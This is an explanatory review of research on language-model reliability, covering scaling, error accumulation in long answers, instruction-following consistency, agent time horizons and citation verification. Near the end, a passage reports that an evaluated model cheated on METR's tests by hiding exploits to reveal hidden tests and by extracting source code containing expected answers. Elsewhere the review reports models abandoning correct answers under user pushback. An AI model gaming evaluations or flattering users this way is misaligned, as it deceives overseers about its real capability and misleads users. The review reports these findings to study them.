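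In a study from April 2025, Uwe Peters and his co-author checked 4,900 summaries of research papers for another kind of error, generalising beyond the original findings. The summaries came from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise, and that newer versions did so more than older ones. DeepSeek, for instance, turned a statement that a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" into a recommendation of a safe and effective treatment. Asking for accuracy doubled the rate of overgeneralisation. Claude was an exception and did well on all the tests. Such summaries contain no invented facts, so the error is easy to miss without reading the paper.

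### What newer models have changed

Much of this older evidence has not lasted. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in how the effect changed with a model's release date, then compared the effect's estimated size in September 2026 with its size in the original paper. They count a finding as expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remains.

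| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | failing questions that need two facts combined, inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in niche fields |
| Persists | 8 | mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, numbers that aren't really random |

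Most of the findings that no longer hold concern failures on tasks with a right answer, such as arithmetic in an unusual number base. The failures on easy questions that worried Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues were broadly similar, and it would be a mistake to cite the LLaMA result to describe models in late 2026. The findings that held up or got stronger mostly concern preferences and judgement. Wei and Karpathy would predict roughly this division, since a developer can automatically mark a sum but not a model's taste.

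A finding can count as "expired" even when a fifth of the original effect remains. In a 2023 experiment that Queen and Zou repeated, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, so a fifth of that effect would be 11%. A model that invented one citation in nine would still be a problem for a lawyer. The newest models did better than that and rarely invented citations, although some models still invented them. A finding can also expire on the fitted trend while the effect stays strong in particular models.

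A bigger problem with using the retest to answer a question about scale is that Queen and Zou track trends by release date, and their panel mixes large and small models. A 2026 model differs from a 2024 model in its training data, its fine-tuning, often in how long it reasons before answering, and perhaps in size. The results are good evidence that *e* has fallen on many tasks within two years, but they don't show how much of the fall came from size. In principle, all of it could have come from the other differences.

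The timing also varied a lot. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, reports that findings that mostly disappeared lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics problems about six weeks after researchers described the habit. Their unusually frequent descriptions of Black women as resilient persisted for more than three years.

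Queen and Zou published the work as a blog post, without peer review. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) considers this an advantage because months in review would probably have made the results stale. That seems right, but no outside reviewer has checked the 50 reproductions. UA.News also reports that Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, says fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones. Total errors can rise even when the error rate per answer falls, if use grows faster than the rate falls.

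At least one of the behaviours that Queen and Zou list as mostly gone, abandoning a correct answer under challenge, seems to persist. In November 2026 researchers at University College London presented a UNESCO-commissioned study of how models handle questions about climate science. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that all 15 models in one experiment gave up correct answers when users kept disagreeing with them. The models answered straightforward questions correctly about 90% of the time, but accuracy dropped by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenge.

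The two results may both be correct, since Queen and Zou repeated a specific older experiment while the London researchers applied pressure over several turns. But persistence can't fully explain the difference, because eight out of ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection. Different prompts or a different subject may have mattered more. A safer reading is that newer models resist the particular challenge researchers described a few years ago, but not user disagreement in every conversation.

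The London study also found that recent models' accuracy varied widely within a single subject. The strongest models were right 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim. On 656 questions about climate policies, which the researchers checked against the En-ROADS simulation tool, models were right only 33.8% of the time about the combined effect of two policies. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. A user who had tested a model on basic climate facts in English would have badly overestimated its accuracy on policy questions.

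### Size within one family

Comparing large and small models from the same family and generation better isolates the effect of size. Such comparisons usually favour larger models. In The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, for example, the hallucination rate falls from 79.5% for the smallest Claude model to 60% for the largest. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that bigger models start their answers better but get worse faster as they write, which such averages hide. He concludes that "Bigger language models are less reliable."

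Chakrabarti's single-author preprint tests eleven models from the Qwen3, Llama and OLMo families, with up to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model wrote long factual answers, and Chakrabarti split these into separate claims and checked whether evidence supported each one. He then estimated how the chance of an unsupported claim changes between the start and the end of an answer. The first two columns below show the Qwen3 results on LongFact++, one of his three sets of questions. The last two columns follow from them by multiplication.

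| Qwen3 model | Error rate at the start | Relative rise by the end | Error rate at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

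The relative rise in errors from the start of an answer to its end gets much steeper with model size, from 14% to 153%. But the largest model makes far fewer errors at the end of its answer than the smallest makes at the start. For a reader who wants true sentences, the 32-billion model is the best choice for every part of the answer. The table shows that larger models are less reliable only if reliability means how little a model deteriorates from its own starting point.

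Part of the steepening is an effect of the measure. A model that is already wrong 63% of the time can't get much worse in relative terms, while one that starts at 11% can double its error rate and still be right most of the time. This badly distorts Chakrabarti's most dramatic figure, a 39-fold growth in deterioration. That figure matches the difference between two Qwen3 models on FActScore, another of his question sets, where the relative rise went from 5.8% to 229.6%. The smaller model started with an error rate of 90.1%, so the rise could have been at most 11%, even if every claim at the end of its answers had been false.

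One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of error (the number of wrong claims for each right one), which have no upper limit. On LongFact++, these odds grow over the course of an answer by a factor of about 1.5 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 3.1 for the largest. By this measure, the deterioration is roughly twice as bad in the largest model as in the smallest, whereas the relative rise makes it look eleven times as bad. It doesn't worsen at all between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Chakrabarti did find an effect, but it is much smaller than his title suggests.

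Results on his other two question sets are mixed. On FActScore, the error rate at the end of an answer falls from about 99% for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 45% for the largest, a bigger improvement than on LongFact++. On WildHallucinations, which asks about people and things that came up in real chatbot conversations, it falls unevenly, and only from about 92% to 85%. The 14-billion model has a lower error rate there than the 32-billion one, at about 70%, and a higher share of supported claims over whole answers (42.3% against 37.1%). The margins of error are wide, but these are questions real users might ask, and the results are better evidence that size can fail to help than the relative rise is.

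Chakrabarti attributes the deterioration to early mistakes leading to later ones. A language model generates each token based on what it has already written, so a false claim becomes part of the basis for the next one. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Here too, the larger model had lower absolute error rates. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%, which implies that the chance after an unsupported one fell from about 80% to about 50%.

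He describes the underlying mechanism with a comparison between the model and a stronger model, which he calls the oracle. Let $p_M(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a possible next token *x*, and $p_O(x)$ the probability that the oracle gives to it. Their disagreement about that token is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

Averaged over the tokens the model might write, the squared disagreement splits exactly into two parts:

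$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The first part is the square of the average disagreement, which Chakrabarti calls bias. The second part, which he calls risk, is how much the disagreement varies between candidate tokens.

Suppose a model is writing a biography and gives equal chances to 1912 and 1913 as the year of a marriage, while the oracle gives 80% to 1912 and 20% to 1913. The disagreement is −0.47 for 1912 and 0.92 for 1913. The average is 0.22, which squares to 0.05, but the variance is 0.48. Nearly all the squared disagreement comes from the risk that the model picks 1913, to which the oracle gives only a 20% chance. If the model writes 1913, the ages and anniversaries that follow will be wrong too.

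Bias and risk both shrink as Qwen3 models grow, but bias shrinks faster, so risk's share rises from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. The oracle in these comparisons was usually a larger Qwen3 model, so the figures measure disagreement with that model rather than with the truth. However, the models' behavior after a first mistake looked similar when Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, a model from another developer, as the oracle.

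He also tried to show that risk causes the later errors. When disagreement was high, he adjusted the model's probabilities so that δ varied less while its average stayed the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because he changed nothing else about the models. But the adjustment requires the oracle, in practice a second, better model, to supervise the first at every step, so it doesn't help if the goal is for a larger model to work without supervision.

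### The same request in different words

A model that answers a question correctly may fail when another user words the same request differently. IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions, includes requests such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words, and a program can check the responses. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scores 95.9%. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that models with such scores could still be very inconsistent.

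Researchers first noticed this sensitivity to small changes in a prompt with a small model, Qwen3-8B. They took 48 requests with a word limit and varied only the limit, from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of the responses fail, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

Dong and colleagues built the full test, IFEval++, from groups of ten closely related prompts, one group for each of IFEval's 541 test cases. Some prompts reword the request. Others add a harmless extra instruction, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs, or change the requirement slightly, such as from at least 400 words to around 450. A model passes a test case only if it satisfies all ten prompts, a measure they call reliable@10.

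GPT-5 had the smallest drop from ordinary accuracy among the 46 models, at 18.3%, which leaves it passing about 78% of the test cases. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B lost 61.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, lost 54.7%. These extremes fit the idea that better models are also steadier, though not every model follows that pattern. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, ranked 17th for accuracy on IFEval but 7th for steadiness on reliable@10.

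The 18.3% drop sounds alarming for a model that is right almost 96% of the time, but any ten-out-of-ten test is harsh. If a model satisfies each prompt with probability *q*, and the failures are independent, it passes all ten with probability

$$q^{10}$$

A model that satisfied 97.6% of prompts, failing about one in 40 at random, would pass 78% of the groups, so GPT-5's result doesn't necessarily mean that rewording confuses it. With a 95.9% success rate per prompt, a model would pass only 66% of the groups if its failures were independent. If the related prompts are about as hard as the originals, GPT-5's failures must therefore cluster on particular test cases, which its users could learn to avoid.

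Having a model produce multiple responses and reject the poor ones was more effective than using a larger model, and it was the best of several remedies Dong and colleagues tried. With this method, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest open model in the test, which has about 17 times as many parameters. IFEval's requirements are easy to check, so the result doesn't show that a small model could catch up in the same way on legal advice.

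### Whether each task has a ceiling

None of these results shows whether errors would keep falling as models grow. Majumdar argues that they can't keep falling on some tasks, because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. He bases his division of tasks into fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable on this argument.

Let *X* be the prompt and *Y* the desired output. *H*(*Y*) measures how uncertain *Y* is before anyone sees the prompt, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) how uncertain it remains afterwards. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

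$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

To translate "My cousin is a teacher" into French, a model must choose between *cousin* for a man and *cousine* for a woman. If four translations were equally likely beforehand (two bits of uncertainty) and the English sentence narrows them down to two (one bit), a model can get at most half the information it needs from the sentence. Even a model a thousand times larger can't determine the cousin's sex from this sentence.

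The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message can't add information about something the message doesn't reveal. The model turns the prompt into an internal representation and that representation into an output, and neither step can recover what the prompt left out. The proof therefore holds for any model design and any amount of training.

It does depend on some assumptions. Each task has a fixed distribution of prompts, hidden context and desired outputs. The model sees the prompt and none of the hidden context, and any randomness in its writing is unrelated to the right answer once the prompt is known. Looking something up or asking the user a question doesn't break the theorem, but it changes the prompt and so raises the ceiling. Majumdar accordingly splits the gap below a perfect score into a part that more context could close and a subjective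 part that no context could close:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

If the user mentions that the cousin is a woman, the first part disappears. The second part makes creative writing unverifiable in his classification.

The ceiling, *R*\*, measures how much of the uncertainty about the answer the prompt removes, not the maximum accuracy. Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time, and the prompt gives no clue either way. Then *R*\* is zero, but a model that always says "yes" is right 90% of the time. A low ceiling therefore doesn't by itself imply a high error rate, and *R*\* can't replace 1 − *e* in the earlier formula.

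Majumdar's decision to count missing world knowledge as hidden context, which lowers the ceiling, is also debatable. The wording of "In what year was Marie Curie born?" allows only one correct answer. A model that gets it wrong has failed to learn a fact that a larger model might have learned. The theorem limits what scale can achieve only when the question itself is incomplete, as in the cousin example.

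Below the ceiling, Majumdar derives a law for how training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls with the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*. In simplified form it is

$$\text{loss} = \max\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}}, \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right) + H(Y \mid X)$$

where the exponents depend on how the training tasks are related to one another. Because of the maximum, the scarcer resource sets the limit. If data is scarce, doubling the number of parameters achieves nothing until there is more data. The last term stays whatever anyone spends. The derivation assumes that a measure of how the parts of an output depend on one another follows a power law, and this assumption carries much more of the argument than anything in the ceiling theorem does.

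Majumdar also has a result about long outputs that fits Chakrabarti's measurements. The accumulated error stays below some bound if each part of an output depends mainly on nearby parts. If distant parts depend on one another, the error can't fall below some minimum, although a perfect verifier that occasionally corrects the text can reduce it. He treats code as the first kind of output and free-form writing as the second. That seems fair for a short function but less so for a large program, where one definition can matter thousands of lines later.

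His evidence comes from benchmark scores. If a ceiling exists, the best models should bunch together below a perfect score. He measured bunching with an index that is close to 1 when the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark are nearly equal. Mathematics benchmarks with strong bunching all had nearly perfect top scores. On most writing benchmarks, the top scores were well below the maximum, and the models bunched on all but one. Among question-answering benchmarks, models bunched well below a perfect score on Natural Questions and QuAC, which contain many ambiguous questions, while simpler tests such as SimpleQA had high scores and less bunching.

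The theory predicts this pattern, but a faulty benchmark could also produce it. If a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, good models would score around 90%, and making them larger would not raise their scores. Writing scores also depend on somebody's judgement of quality, so a plateau could reflect the judge's limits instead of the writers'. Supplying the missing context would give better evidence. If clarifying an ambiguous question raises a model's score, but giving the original question to a larger model does not, then the prompt was limiting the score.

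## Agents: does reliability keep pace with accuracy?

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It might search the web, run code or change an airline booking, and it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Even a very accurate model can do badly at this, because small error rates add up over a long task. If a task has *n* steps, all of them have to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *s*, then the chance of finishing it is

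$$P = s^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. It has to get 99.9% of steps right to finish the longer task 90% of the time. Chakrabarti found that mistakes also build up within a single written answer, but an agent's mistakes can damage files and bookings.

The formula treats every mistake as fatal, which is often wrong. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes. A step then ruins the task only if it fails and the repair fails too:

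$$P = \left[1 - (1-s)(1-c)\right]^n$$

With *s* at 0.99 and *c* at 0.9, the agent finishes 90% of 100-step tasks, although its individual steps are no better than before. To recover from an error, an agent needs a check during the work and a way to undo the damage. A programming agent often has both, since a failed test reveals the bug and the code can be edited. An agent that has just sent a refund to the wrong customer may have neither. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators also measure recoverability in systems that act on the outside world, and that they measure the whole course of a task as well as its result.

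### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In a 2026 study at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that people usually find easy but that require browsing the web, opening files and combining facts. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

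Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, made tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. They grouped their twelve metrics into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar cost | Outcomes vary between runs, even in the newest models |
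| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, when requests are reworded | Near the maximum for failures and formats, very uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC of stated confidence, and the Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration has improved, AUROC only on τ-bench |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of the violations | Fewer violations in the newest models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

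The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that τ-bench allows only a narrow set of actions, so an agent that reads a reworded request slightly differently still makes much the same tool calls. On GAIA, the same difference can lead to a completely different web search. They acknowledge that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the test procedure may also have contributed. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so the result on one task changes its accuracy score by nearly four percentage points.

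On τ-bench, the structured benchmark, agents were badly overconfident, and most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying failed tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, by contrast, most models could raise their accuracy somewhat by withholding the answers they were least sure of, although this ability had hardly improved in newer models.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from one run to the next.

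The near-perfect scores for handling tool failures are weak evidence that agents recover well, because the test was easy. According to the published procedure, a fault hit 20% of tool calls, and up to three retries then succeeded with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would have ended in a lasting failure. A tool that fails also usually returns an error message, so the agent knows that something went wrong, but it gets no similar warning when it misreads a request.

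### A score that ignores accuracy

Outcome consistency was the hardest metric for the agents. For each of the *T* tasks, let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed. The score is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at every task scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64, and one that fails on 90% scores the same, since (0.2 − 1)² is also 0.64. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds at random half the time gets 0, although with five attempts per task its measured score would average about 0.2 by chance. The robustness scores can also be high for an agent that usually fails. An agent whose accuracy stays at 20% when requests are reworded scores 1, while one that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8.

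Neither accuracy nor consistency alone shows whether anyone should use an agent. Consistency can fall because an agent has improved. If an old model always failed a task and a new one solves it 40% of the time, the consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04. Reliability may lag behind accuracy partly because models now solve some tasks only part of the time. The GAIA results offer some support for this, since a few models were more consistent on the harder questions, probably because they failed them every time.

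Rabanser and colleagues answer the related objection that reliability is redundant because a capable enough model would also be reliable. They agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but say current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Below 100%, the metric can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. An agent with 60% accuracy scores 1 if it always fails the same 40% of tasks, which its users can learn to avoid. It scores 0.04 if it succeeds on 60% of its attempts at each task.

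That is a good answer when two agents have the same accuracy, but it is less convincing for the trend over time, which compares models with very different accuracy. The calibration and rewording results are easier to interpret for that trend, because an agent doesn't get worse at them merely by starting to solve harder tasks.

### Half the time and four times in five

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures reliability and accuracy on the same scale. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80%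 success rate. These horizons measure task difficulty rather than how long agents take, which is usually much less time than people need.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
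| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

The first four rows use METR's original task set, and the last row uses a newer, larger one. The o3 and GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the newer set.

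The step formula gives a prediction for the last column. In an essay from May 2025, Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would take. Its success rate then halves over a fixed length of task, as a radioactive sample does over its half-life. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. With *T*₅₀ and *T*₈₀ for the two horizons,

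$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

All five models fall below this. Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.25 close enough given the noisy data, but Claude Opus 4.5's 0.09 is much further off. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to have become much better at occasionally finishing long tasks, but hardly any better at finishing short ones reliably. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* notes that its 80% horizon was even below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model.

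### What a wide gap means

Part of that gap may come from the curve METR fits. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which tend to push the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would rise from 0.09 to 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. The data are also thin, and a comment on *How to game the METR plot* gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon that runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

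Ord himself has dropped the constant failure rate. In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival:

$$P(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$$

Here λ sets how quickly an agent fails overall, and *k* sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a much lower λ, but *k* showed no relation to model size. This suggests that bigger models make fewer mistakes without becoming better at recovering from them, though Hamilton warns against reading too much into estimates from so little data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's main finding.

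On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the two horizons is 0.32 raised to the power 1/*k*. That is 0.15 for an agent with a *k* of 0.6 and only 0.05 for people, so by this estimate people have a wider gap than AI agents do. A wide gap means that success declines slowly as tasks get longer, not simply that the worker is unreliable. If two workers have the same 50% horizon, the one with the wider gap does worse on short tasks and better on very long ones.

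An agent's average failure rate can also fall as tasks go on because some tasks are easier than others of the same length. If the agent fails most of the hard ones early, the tasks still going will mostly be easy, and the rate will fall even if the agent never corrects a mistake. Ord raised this possibility in his first essay, and METR's data fit it quite well. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were constant, tasks of equal length would be equally risky, so there would be no such groups.

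*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes another way to get METR's results without modeling a task as a series of steps. It treats a task as an opponent whose strength grows with the task's length, as in a chess rating system. In the simplest version, an agent has four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance, of succeeding at a task a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. The predicted ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore 0.25, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On this account, longer tasks are harder whether or not they offer more chances to make a mistake.

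OpenAI's figures for its own research work also do not fit the half-life model. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. That predicts about 21% for the longer tasks now and 5% in March, both well below the actual results. However, staff choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved.

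### Longer horizons and the three views

Supporters of general improvement can point out that the 50% and 80% horizons both keep getting longer. The 80% horizon grew about twelvefold, from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to just over three hours for Mythos Preview, although the tasks changed in between. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. An 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon would then trail it by two doublings, or 14 months at the seven-month doubling time in Ord's first essay.

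But much useful work needs 99% reliability or better, and nobody has measured that horizon. METR says measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons puts its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which shows that such extrapolation is unreliable. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. Ord notes that a Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though both fit the data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 easy tasks to tell the two curves apart.

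The main point in favour of the task-bound view is that a program could score METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart suggested. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

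OpenAI's figures fit the task-bound view less well. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. The agents are very uneven, as that view implies, but code is among the easiest kinds of work to test, so being easy to check evidently isn't enough to make agents reliable at a task.

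Those who favour trained checkers can draw on Hamilton's suggestion that developers train agents to fail less as a task goes on, as people do. If larger models make fewer mistakes but are no better at recovering from them, noticing one's own mistakes may be a separate skill that needs its own training. The evidence for that premise is weak, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curves.

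An agent whose work is checked can also learn to get round the check. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks instead.

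## Citation verification: what it catches and what carries over

An agent can cheat on a test that it can reach. Citation checks are harder to fool because they rely on records outside the model, such as a library catalogue, a court database or the cited paper itself. Suppose a model writes that a blood-pressure drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a 2019 trial. A full check of that sentence has five steps:

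1. extract the reference and split it into author, title, year, journal and DOI (the identifier a publisher assigns to an article)
2. search a catalogue for the title
3. compare each field with the catalogue's record
4. open the trial report and find the relevant passage
5. decide whether the passage supports the claim about strokes

The first three steps test reference grounding, and a program can do most of that testing. The last two test content grounding and need a person or another model to do the reading.

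### Looking up the reference

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A title search in two large open catalogues matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were real, but were news articles or reports, or had badly extracted titles. The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to set aside the non-academic items, which left 2.33% unmatched. They then extracted the titles again, which left 1.54%, and searched for those on Google Scholar.

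Some real works still went unmatched because they appear in no catalogue, so the researchers measured how many references went unmatched before ChatGPT and counted only the increase since then as invented. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law, the social sciences and the humanities.

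When so few references are invented, a lookup that wrongly flagged just 1% of the real ones would produce mostly false alarms. Out of 100,000 arXiv references, about 390 would be invented, and the lookup would wrongly flag about 996 of the rest.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, at least one reference pointed to a work that didn't seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The other 13 stayed unclear, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English. Another company, GPTZero, screened over 700,000 citations in submissions to a machine-learning conference and flagged 9,000 for people to check.

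Many invented references also contain pieces of real ones. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dental paper that cited one of his preprints under an altered title, named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that didn't lead to his work. A title search that allows inexact matches might accept such a reference, so a check also needs to compare the other fields.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for full bibliographic entries, with web search switched on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Field accuracy fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for recent ones. The models searched for nearly all of the recent papers, so the weak point was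 how they used the search results.

Rao and Callison-Burch then tried to correct the entries with clibib, a short program that fetches the publisher's record. In one arrangement, the model searched the web, called clibib and wrote the entry in a single process. For GPT-5 and Claude, this raised accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3% of fields, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong. In the other, a program fetched the record first, and the model then compared it with its earlier entry without using tools. Across all three models, accuracy reached 91.5% of fields and 78.3% of whole entries, and only 0.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong.

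They conclude that correction works better when search and revision are separate. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the separated version because its lookup started from the web address or DOI in the researchers' own records, while the model in the single process had to find the right paper itself. The answer key also came largely from clibib. Someone with a doubtful reference has no correct DOI to start from, so they should probably expect less than 78.3%.

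Catalogues also cover some fields better than others. In the single-process tests, clibib found a record for 97.2% of lookups in quantum computing but only 81.8% in artificial intelligence, where many papers appear at workshops or as preprints. Clibib rarely helped when a model had described the wrong paper. Only 2 of 14 such entries became fully correct in the separated version, compared with 57.9% of entries with one or two wrong fields.

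### A real source that doesn't support the claim

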